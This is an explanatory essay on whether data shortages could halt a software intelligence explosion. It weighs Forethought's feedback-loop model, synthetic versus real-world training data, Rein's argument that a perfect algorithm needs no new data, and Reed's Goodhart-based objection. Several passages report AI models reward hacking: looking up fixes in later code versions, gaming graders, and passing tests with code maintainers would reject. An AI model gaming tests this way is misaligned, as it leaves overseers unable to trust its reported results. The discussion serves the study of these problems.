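# Can a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion if better algorithms need only existing and synthetic data?

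## Training data, synthetic data and the idea of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate and end up far above human ability. Much of the current debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which the gains come from better algorithms and data while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. People who expect this version think it could be fast because better software doesn't require new factories, as more chips would. AI might go from matching human AI researchers to superintelligence in only months, outperforming the best human experts first in AI research and then possibly in nearly every field.

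A common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data, and faster AI research does not make people write, work or run laboratory experiments any faster. A data bottleneck is a limit on AI progress caused by a lack of suitable training data, regardless of computing power and research effort. Whether one would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how the explosion would work and what data the models need.

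### The feedback loop

The account in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies such scenarios, comes down to four steps:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. They pick the questions, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.
2. Their research produces better software. "Software" here covers everything except the chips: the design of the model, the methods for finding or making good data, and the training algorithm, which is the whole procedure that turns data and computing power into a trained model.
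3. With better software, the same chips can train a more capable AI researcher or run more copies of the existing one.
4. The enlarged workforce returns to step 1 and gets more research done per month than before.

Diminishing returns, however, slow progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements early. Forethought illustrates the two opposing effects with a toy model. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling grows.

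| Efficiency doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the number triples each time | Months taken | Papers needed if the number grows by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed for each doubling triples while the workforce doubles, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress peters out. If the number grows by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and in theory an infinite number of doublings fits into eight months. Physical limits would end the process after a finite number of doublings.

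The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort spent so far. Self-improvement accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the table, r settles at about 0.6 in the fizzling case and about 1.7 in the explosive case. For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The workforce meanwhile doubles, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

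An r below 1 can still allow a lot of progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Forethought calculates a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year, after which progress slows considerably. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Data becomes relevant at step 2. An article in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as the fall over time in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, due to better algorithms or better data. The writer's own best guess, which is not an Epoch AI estimate, is that this requirement is currently falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The writer thinks much of the gain may come from better data. Anyone who extrapolates this trend therefore assumes, even if only implicitly, that AI researchers will keep finding or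 making better data.

### How laboratories train a frontier model

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text from the web, books and public code. What a model does well after this stage depends heavily on what people have written down. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay that traces gaps in models' abilities to gaps in their data, points out that early language models handled recipes and gift ideas well and mathematics badly. It attributes the later success with code to an unusually rich public record. Some 28 million code repositories are public, and many preserve every revision along with the arguments people had about it.

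A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not reliably carry out a job, so laboratories also train it on expert demonstrations. They use trajectories, which are step-by-step records of someone or something carrying out a task. A lawyer might write out how to work through a contract, or an engineer might record how she tracked down a fault, and the model learns to imitate the steps. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose.

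In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries a task many times and a scoring rule grades the attempts. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. The task and its scoring rule together make up an RL environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe several kinds. In one, the model must fix a bug in a copy of a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests to check the fix. In another, the model must build a table of revenue by region in an imitation spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

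Good environments are hard to make. A model learns nothing from comparing its attempts at a task if they all fail or all succeed. Developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and they may discard a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Models therefore need harder tasks as they improve. Models also find ways to score well without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. For instance, they may look up the fix in a later version of the same software project. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

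One stage of training can produce data for another. Successful attempts from reinforcement learning can serve as demonstrations from which another model learns the skill by imitation. A laboratory can therefore pay for a difficult piece of training once and reuse the results cheaply.

### Real-world data, synthetic data and three kinds of shortage

Real-world data are records of people, nature, markets or machines that can be collected only by observing or acting outside the data centre. They include web text that people wrote, a banker's recorded keystrokes and readings from a chemistry experiment. Synthetic data are training material that computers generate, such as rewritten text, problems with their solutions, games that a program plays against itself and simulated experience.

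RL environments combine synthetic data with human work. The model's attempts are synthetic, and a laboratory with enough chips can produce millions of them. But engineers usually build the environment, often from software that other people wrote for real users, and an expert may have written the grading rule. A model described as having "learned from synthetic data" may therefore also have depended on a good deal of human work.

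A laboratory also cannot simply ask a model for more text and train on the output, because the output can be repetitive. *The Jagged AI Frontier* reports that when Anthropic's model Claude was asked for a short story about a historic event, three stories out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. The essay describes two remedies. The developer can base the request on an existing document, such as an encyclopaedia article, so that the facts and the variety come from outside the model. The developer can also check each output with a verifier and keep only the correct answers. Software tests and proof checkers do this well, but much of science has no equivalent, because checking a claim about the physical world often requires a physical experiment.

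Whether synthetic data can help also depends on whether the existing data lacks quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adopts this distinction from the researcher Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means there is too little of a kind of data that already exists, such as encyclopaedia articles or coding environments at the present level of difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data include examples of a skill, but not good enough ones. A laboratory might have plenty of solutions to difficult mathematics problems and still want careful step-by-step ones from experts. A shortage of coverage means the knowledge or skill is absent from the data. For example, nothing on the web may explain how to run a particular machine in a particular factory. Step-by-step records of an analyst building a financial model are rare,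 although finished models are easy to find. Scientific papers also report results but mostly leave out the failed attempts and conversations that led to them.

Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage need different remedies. A model can increase the quantity of data by rephrasing articles or varying problems, and filtering out bad material raises the average quality. Neither does much to improve coverage. Rewriting documents that never mention a particular factory machine's quirks will not reveal them, although a sufficiently capable learner might work some of them out from related knowledge or need very little practice on the machine itself. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over how much such a learner could work out and how little practice it would need.

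### How much text there is, and what laboratories pay for other data

Public human-written text is the part of the data supply that has been carefully estimated, though the estimate is now old. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the stock at around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, which published the work, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts "effective" tokens, which means it includes only text good enough for training and adjusts for models usefully reading the same text more than once. If the trends of the time continued, models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

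Nobody seems to have published a better estimate of the effective stock of text since the figure of 300 trillion tokens. In 2024 the largest training sets held tens of trillions of tokens, up from hundreds of billions in 2020, so models were using perhaps a tenth of that stock. The leading laboratories do not disclose the size of their current training sets, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has used all of it. That estimate leaves out private text, such as e-mail and company documents, to which the laboratories have at best partial access.

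The date when training data runs out matters less than it once did, because laboratories have found other ways to improve their models. Forethought thinks that the limited supply of good internet text held progress back in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up. Those techniques also need data, much of which has to be bought from people.

It is hard to establish how much the laboratories spend on this data. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, gives a rough estimate of more than $10 billion for that year, most of it from about five companies, but notes that no good statistics exist. Published figures differ even for a single supplier. The article gives the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, as a reported $870 million, while SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries,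 puts it above $1.4 billion.

The figures for 2026 are partial but point to rapid growth. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document reported by The Information and relayed in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments alone in the year from September 2025. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

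Prices for single items show roughly what this money buys. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In China, sellers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions in an application and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work, according to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical reinforcement learning task. One environment company estimates that a laboratory then spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task, so a badly made task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

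This spending on data is small compared with spending on computing. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is about as much as The Verge roughly estimates the entire industry spent on data in 2025. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, by Epoch AI's count. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because part of the compute spending goes on serving customers, and payments to outside data suppliers leave out the staff and chips that laboratories use to make data themselves. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that data generation takes around 20% of compute, which would come to billions of dollars per company.

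Even so, the laboratories could probably afford to buy several times as much data as they do, so money may not be the main constraint. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts is fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work is difficult as their numbers grow. Organising this takes time, and there would be very little time during an intelligence explosion. AI systems that did a year of research in a month would still have to wait a year for a year's worth of factory records.

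As an extreme case, suppose that AI systems take over AI research at a laboratory, and that from then on the laboratory can collect no new data from the outside world. It keeps its chips, its archive of text, its demonstrations and environments, and anything its models can generate from them. The researcher David Rein argued in May 2026 that a good enough training algorithm could reach superintelligence with only these resources, while others think the systems would soon run short of things to learn.

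## The argument that a good enough algorithm needs no new data

Herbie Bradley doubts that AI inside a laboratory could keep improving without depending on the outside world. Tom Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) quotes his advice not to think of an AI laboratory as "a black box separate from the world". David Rein works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might become. In a reply to Bradley on X on 26 May 2026, Rein argued that if someone handed you a "training algorithm from God", you could train a superintelligence on data that people have already collected. On this view, an intelligence explosion depends on whether algorithms would keep improving fast enough as new ideas get harder to find.

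Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model's ability depends on its data, its computing power and its training algorithm, and a better algorithm can reach the same ability with less data.
2. Some possible training algorithm would produce a superintelligence from the real-world data already collected, together with whatever AI systems can generate.
3. AI systems that have taken over AI research can improve training algorithms without collecting new real-world data.
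4. So a lack of new real-world data does not put a ceiling on AI progress. How far progress goes, and how fast, depends on how quickly algorithms improve as ideas get harder to find.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The thought experiment is about premise 2. Premise 3 is needed to get from the possibility of such algorithms to a reason to expect an intelligence explosion, and the thought experiment relies on God for that step.

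The plausibility of premise 2 depends on what "superintelligence" means. If it means outperforming the best experts in AI research, most of the relevant material is already in the laboratory, including the code, the papers and the chips for running experiments. If it means outperforming the best experts in nearly every field, a model would also have to learn nursing, chip manufacturing and courtroom work from the same data.

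Forethought's forecast assumes less. In it, AI becomes superintelligent at AI research inside a data centre and designs a learning algorithm about as data-efficient as a person, or more so. AI then learns other jobs from new recordings of people at work, which Forethought thinks would take a few months to gather. Because this last step uses new real-world data, the forecast could be right even if premise 2 is false for nearly every field.

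### Existence, cost and discovery

Rein's argument can easily be read as claiming that a good enough algorithm exists, that it would run on affordable computing power, or that automated researchers would find it. These claims are different, because an algorithm could exist but need more chips than the world will ever make, or it could run on affordable computing power but take a century to find.

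The human brain is the usual evidence that such an algorithm exists. According to a footnote in Forethought's newsletter, today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. If the stock of good public text is around 300 trillion tokens, an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would have plenty of data, since that is about 1.5 million times as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood.

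The human case is weaker evidence than it seems. Besides studying an archive, people try things, see what happens and ask about whatever confuses them, and Rein's condition removes most of that contact with the world. No person has been superintelligent in nearly every field, so we cannot infer from the human case how much a system that was superintelligent could learn from the archive.

God could also satisfy premise 2 trivially, by handing over a "training algorithm" that already contains a finished superintelligence and so needs no data. The thought experiment is about learning only if the algorithm is general and doesn't come with the facts already written in.

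According to an argument posted with an essay by the blogger Dynomight, a general algorithm could be quite small. People can learn to program computers, which nothing in their evolutionary past prepared them for. So, the reasoning goes, whatever the human genome contributes must be highly general information about intelligence, between a few bits and several megabytes long. That is tiny compared with hundreds of trillions of tokens, and an algorithm of that size could not contain most of what a superintelligence would know.

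A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points to research in which a learner with built-in assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. Some of what looks like a better algorithm may therefore be prior knowledge about the world, which evolution acquired through a very long period of trial and error. Whether AI researchers could acquire the equivalent without new data is a separate dispute.

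An algorithm that needs little data may still need too much computing power to run. Solomonoff induction is about as close as mathematics has come to a perfect training algorithm, but no one can run it. It predicts by considering every explanation a computer program could express and giving more weight to the shorter ones. As another commenter on the essay remarks, it needs infinite computing power, though it doesn't need enormous amounts of data unless the thing to be learned is enormously complex.

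Practical algorithms can have a milder version of the same problem. The essay argues that most of the plausible ways to make AI learn from less data would use more computing power than today's leading systems, both in training and in use. In the discussion below the essay, for example, its author gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-learning program could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience. The enlarged program would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer.

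The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks training could take far less computation. Byrnes guesses that "one consumer gaming GPU", a single graphics chip, would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch. The guess is based mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. A commenter replied that such a chip might take years or decades to finish the training. These views are many orders of magnitude apart, and the thought experiment doesn't help choose between them because it leaves out computing hardware.

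The difference between needing less data and needing less computing power is crucial for a software intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. An algorithm that needs a thousandth of the data but a thousand times the computing power would end a laboratory's data shortage and leave it short of chips.

Someone also has to find the algorithm. Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think that current methods lack something fundamental. Byrnes concludes that much better algorithms remain to be discovered, while Bouchard concludes that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows how to supply what is missing. They could both be right about what is possible and still disagree by decades about when it will happen.

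According to Dwarkesh, the laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how models can learn from less data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor unaided. Once someone finds a good method, it can spread quickly. During 2025, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became central to training every leading model.

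*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that after AI has fully automated AI research, software efficiency will improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress would happen in one year or less, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would.

These numbers are uncertain. In a comment on the paper, its author says the figure for the limits came largely from asking people how far efficiency could rise beyond the brain's level and then having others review the guesses. The author calls the result "especially speculative". The paper also measures efficiency in computing power, and an algorithm that needs less computing power to train does not necessarily need less data.

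The thought experiment therefore supports only the claim that a good enough algorithm exists, and only indirectly. Readers imagine a perfect learner and judge whether the collected data would be enough for it. Anyone who answers yes has accepted premise 2, but has learned nothing about what the algorithm would cost or how anyone would discover it.

### What counts as running out of data

Under Rein's condition, the laboratory can't use new real-world data but can train on as much synthetic data as its AI systems can generate. A shortage of data holds up progress only if the next improvement needs data that nobody has collected and that the AI cannot yet generate.

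The data bottleneck is the material an AI needs to train on to improve further but can neither find in the real-world data already collected nor generate from that data. As the AI gets better, it can generate more useful material, so the bottleneck can shrink without anyone collecting new real-world data. A better training algorithm helps separately by reducing how much material the AI needs.

Reinforcement learning is an example of how G(a) grows. Dwarkesh describes it as a way to use computing power to generate data, which works only where the model already has some chance of getting the answer right.

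If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 128 attempts has about a 1.3% chance of containing a correct one. If an improved model solves the same task once in 100 attempts, the chance is 72%. The task has gone from nearly useless to a good source of training data, although no one has collected any new data.

But the bottleneck may not keep shrinking, because N(a) can also grow. A model that has mastered week-long research projects may next need good examples of year-long ones, and its ability to produce them may lag behind its need for them. Reed's essay and Rein's argument differ partly on whether generation will catch up. Rein's side expects it to, while sceptics see cases where it can't get started. Transformer describes their worry as a catch-22, in which models understand messy real-world settings too poorly to generate realistic data about them and can't understand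 them better without such data. In the calculation above, the chance of success would be so close to zero that extra attempts don't help.

Some facts also cannot be worked out from existing data at any level of ability. A superintelligence might make an excellent guess at the result of a blood test that nobody has carried out, but it could not be certain without the test. How much this matters depends on how many such facts superintelligence requires, which is likely to differ greatly between AI research and running a hospital.

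### Borderline cases

The boundary between new real-world data and generated data is unclear, and some of the data most useful for an intelligence explosion falls near it.

Rein's condition allows the results of AI training experiments because they come from machines inside the data centre. These results are still new information, since nobody knows how well a new model design will work until somebody trains it. AI research could therefore continue without data from outside the data centre, unlike most sciences; a drug company under the same condition would have to stop testing drugs.

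Forethought emphasizes this point. If an AI system is bad at some part of AI research, the company can watch it fail at the real task, write better demonstrations, build tests and try again. Experiments can also reuse data. A laboratory can compare a thousand training algorithms on the same body of text, so running a thousand times as many experiments takes much more computing power but no more data.

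An experiment can show which algorithm scores better on the available tests, but Reed doubts that this is enough to tell which would learn better in the world. Forethought expects human researchers to keep contributing demonstrations and grading rules until fairly deep into the explosion. Those contributions would be new records of people, so a strict reading of Rein's condition excludes them, even if they come from the lab's own staff.

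Logs of users' sessions contain information from outside the laboratory, so they are not purely synthetic data. When an accountant uses a chatbot to sort out a company's books, the conversation takes place on the laboratory's servers, but the accountant provides the problem, the corrections and a reaction to the result. Only logs stored before the cut-off count as existing data. Reed argues that laboratories can get this kind of information only by deploying their models and persuading customers to share it.

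Even the stored logs may be partly unusable. Forethought observes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising "we will never train on your data". Still, a real laboratory would probably keep serving at least some customers during an intelligence explosion and learn something from them. Rein's condition is harsher than what any company is likely to face, so if the argument works under that condition, it should also work in practice.

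A simulator fitted to old measurements is harder to classify. Its output is synthetic, so the condition allows a laboratory to generate any amount of it. But the simulator's accuracy about the world comes from the measurements and its designers' assumptions. Running it for longer adds no measurements, though it can reveal consequences that nobody had noticed.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one example, Ctrl-World, in a newsletter. Ctrl-World is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions, and it lets robots practise in an imagined environment. Its developers used it to rank control programs, and the rankings agreed well with those from real robots. Training on its synthetic data also raised the robots' success rates.

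That is encouraging for Rein's side, but the developers needed real robots to find out that the rankings agreed. Under Rein's condition, a laboratory could build Ctrl-World from old recordings and hold some of them back to test it. But it could not directly check whether the simulator was right about a kitchen unlike any in the recordings.

### Bradley's reply

Bradley answered that this amounts to assuming a miracle. Dwarkesh similarly complains that in discussions of the intelligence explosion, some people dismiss any speed-up and others "just assume that God pops out the other end".

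If someone offers the thought experiment as a forecast, Bradley is right. The claim that we would not need more data with a perfect algorithm does not imply that anyone will have one. One could argue in the same way that energy shortages don't matter, by imagining a perfect power station.

The history of AI doesn't give this argument much support either. Much of the past software progress may have come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may also have come from a few algorithmic changes, whose benefits grow with the scale of computing. If so, there have been fewer purely algorithmic advances than the usual trend lines imply.

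But the argument does not require a single breakthrough. Suppose that, with the algorithm unchanged, each further step in ability would require ten times as much data. A laboratory with a fixed stock of data could still take the next step if it first found an algorithm that learned the same things from a tenth of the data. Each later step would need another tenfold improvement, or a smaller one if the laboratory's AI could generate part of the missing data.

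In this version, what "keeping pace" would require depends on r_D, the data counterpart of the returns parameter r. It is the number of times the data requirement halves for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each tenfold saving in data requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 10^(1/r_D). If r_D is 2, that is roughly a threefold increase, which a growing workforce of AI researchers might supply quickly. If r_D is 0.5, it is a hundredfold increase, and progress could well stall.

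The published estimates are of r, which concerns computing power, and even those are shaky. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, because the empirical work so far has relied on flawed data and models. The evidence on data efficiency is worse. Forethought finds it unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from each token than they used to, and Dwarkesh is not sure that there has been much progress over the last few years. Rein's argument depends on how fast this efficiency improves, which nobody seems to have measured well.

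Only the argument's point about the burden of proof survives Bradley's reply. Counting the remaining tokens cannot show that an intelligence explosion will stop, because the number of tokens a model needs depends on the algorithm. Anyone who predicts a halt must also argue that algorithms will improve too slowly, or that no algorithm could do without the missing information.

The laboratories are acting as if they will still need data for some time. In *A Stargate for Data*, Depue projects that they will be spending more than $100 billion a year on it by 2030. This is weak evidence against Rein's argument, because a company with products to sell would buy data today even if it expected a much better algorithm in three years.

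Rein was more cautious than the thought experiment might suggest in an interview published in January 2026, Daniel Filan's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said that computing power and data might be "highly complementary" to research labour, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. If so, a lack of chips and data could still hold up progress even if research effort grew by several orders of magnitude. This is compatible with the later argument, because researchers might need a lot of new data to find a perfect algorithm, even if the algorithm itself needed none.

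Bradley thinks that the algorithm would be hard to find and that much of the world is hard to simulate. If Bradley is right about simulation, premise 2 may be false for most fields outside AI research, however good the algorithm is.

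## The argument that superintelligence needs practice in the real world

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues at length against the idea that existing and synthetic data could be enough. *The Goodhart Singularity* accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. But Reed doesn't think a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would then work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. The argument has five steps:

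1. Skill at most tasks comes from practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Better sample efficiency, which means learning more from less data, is no help where the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply the missing data. Isolated AI researchers couldn't tell whether they were improving at a task they couldn't observe, and some data comes into existence only when people buy, vote or bargain.
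5. In most fields other than coding, superintelligence therefore has to wait until companies have deployed AI throughout the economy and learned from the results.

Reed argues that superintelligence needs slow and expensive contact with the world, so automating AI research would not be enough to produce it quickly. Reed does not think that superintelligence is impossible.

### Descriptions and performances

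Reed argues that skill comes from practice and cites the unevenness of AI's abilities as evidence. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were still far from able to work as lawyers, and they could still lose at tic-tac-toe. That would be odd if a single general ability were growing, but it makes sense if models get good at whatever they practise. Reed also points to Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix one failure seen in a leading model.

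Reed admits that reinforcement learning might generalise better than this suggests, but would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by May 2026. Some evidence has appeared since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model solved two open problems in black hole physics. Nobody could have trained it on the solutions, although it had probably practised a lot of physics and mathematics.

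The claim about missing data relies on a distinction between descriptions, which are writing about a task, such as advice, commentary or a memoir, and performances, which are records of the steps someone took while doing it. In programming the two are nearly the same, because the code on a public site like GitHub is the work itself. For most other jobs, the available data are mainly descriptions. Reed writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of start-up funding).

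Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, on chess commentary instead of games. Similarly, Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Reed attributes this to training that rewards advice for looking good, whether or not it wins games.

Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. On this view, AI companies now lack data for most tasks comparable to what the internet provided for coding.

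### Whether the relevant data is really zero

The third step is a direct objection to David Rein's thought experiment about a perfect training algorithm. An algorithm that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing if no relevant data exists.

But the amount of relevant data depends partly on the learner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's models learn as much from 10,000 pages about fundraising as from one complete record of a negotiation. A million pages are then equivalent to 100 records. A better learner that needed only 100 pages to learn the same amount would get the equivalent of 10,000 records from the same million pages. The amount of relevant data stays at zero only if no possible learner could learn anything useful from descriptions.

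People do learn some things from descriptions. A founder raising a Series B for the first time has no earlier attempts of their own to study, but has read about the process and talked to people who have been through it. No first-term American president has practised being president. Both manage with books, analogies to earlier jobs and some early mistakes.

Reed could fairly answer that these people have had plenty of practice at related tasks. The founder has spent a lifetime persuading people, and the president has usually spent decades in politics. They also get to make the early mistakes, which an isolated AI does not. The human examples count against the claim that there is no relevant data, but they don't show that reading is enough.

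If a system needed only a few real-world attempts to learn a skill, the need for practice would delay it very little. Suppose a very efficient learner needed twenty real negotiations to become better than any human negotiator. Reed would be right that it could not reach that level in isolation, but a company could arrange twenty negotiations in a few weeks.

The board games are weaker evidence than they seem. AlphaZero needed no commentary or records of human games because it was given the rules and could play against itself. Dominion also has published rules, so a laboratory could write a simulator and have Claude play as many games as needed. Describing the game and playing it are different skills, but synthetic data from those games could teach Claude to play. Fundraising and diplomacy are harder because they have no complete rules to program and no automatic way to judge performance.

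### Goodhart's law in an isolated laboratory

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A school judged only on exam results may drill its pupils in exam technique, which makes the results a less reliable measure of what they know.

Reed expects something similar in an isolated laboratory. The automated researchers would try many changes to a model and keep the ones that raised its test scores. Some changes would make the model better at the task, while others would exploit mistakes in the test, and the researchers couldn't distinguish them without access to the real task. Reed asks how Claude 8 could determine whether a new algorithm had made Claude 9 better at becoming president if Claude 8 had only a "Become-POTUS eval". In a footnote, Reed credits the blogger Scott Alexander with a similar point about restaurants, where the only informative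 test is to open one and try to run it.

The damage this does depends on the kind of errors in the test. Suppose each candidate model's score is its true ability plus an independent error, and ability and error both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of the top scorer's lead over the other candidates would be real, however many candidates there are, so progress would continue but more slowly than it appeared to.

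It's much worse if a few candidates find a way to cheat the grader. The errors in their scores could be far larger than any real difference in ability, so the researchers would mostly be selecting cheats. Reed's argument works only if something like this happens, or if the test has almost nothing to do with the task.

### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

Reed's main evidence comes from coding, where automatic checking works unusually well. According to the essay, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that "AI auto-graders" accept on SWE-bench, a set of problems taken from real software projects. The solutions were graded by ordinary software tests, not by an AI, but the figure is about right.

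The original study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR adjusted the AI results to account for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

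Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when measured by maintainers' decisions than by the tests. Some rejected changes were merely untidy, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, but only at tasks of about 8 minutes if it meant maintainers' approval.

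This is good evidence that passing a test is not the same as doing the job. Reed also claims that companies can raise SWE-bench scores without raising merge rates, but the study doesn't show that. Maintainers' approval rose along with the scores, apparently more slowly, though METR calls the evidence for the slower rise weak. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

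The models in that study are now more than a year old. The version of SWE-bench that METR used, SWE-bench Verified, also no longer gives a meaningful signal, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the success rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the faulty tests rejected correct code, and others accepted incomplete code.

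The coding company Cognition has tried to build a grader that agrees with maintainers. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would look for in a change. Some faults would stop them from merging it, but others, such as poor readability, might not. Software tests check some of these criteria and a language model judges others. Each task's author then tries to get a bad solution past the grader, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might.

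Scores on FrontierCode started low. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, though part of that gap is probably because FrontierCode's tasks are harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a more demanding version in October, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first on it with 45.5%. These scores are weighted totals in which any solution with a serious fault gets zero, so they are not the percentage of changes that a maintainer would merge.

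The new version of FrontierCode also shows that an easier test can hide how much better one model is than another. Opus 5.5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the easier, previous version and by about 28 points on the new one.

FrontierCode suggests that Goodhart's law is manageable in coding, because graders can improve along with the models. But the improvement came from people who had run software projects for years. An isolated laboratory would need equally good graders for nursing or diplomacy, and it might employ nobody who knew what good work looked like in those fields.

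### Hayek and data that doesn't exist yet

Reed also argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not generate some kinds of data. Nobody can collect customers' reactions to a product before it exists, and Reed thinks nobody can simulate them reliably either, because they depend on what millions of people know and want. The essay calls this a "Hayekian point", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and notes that Ludwig von Mises made it earlier.

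Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that finding the best use of a society's resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts, but the facts are scattered among many people who each know only a few of them. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a planner cannot get it from statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter.

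Prices solve much of the problem without anyone gathering the facts in one place. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know why.

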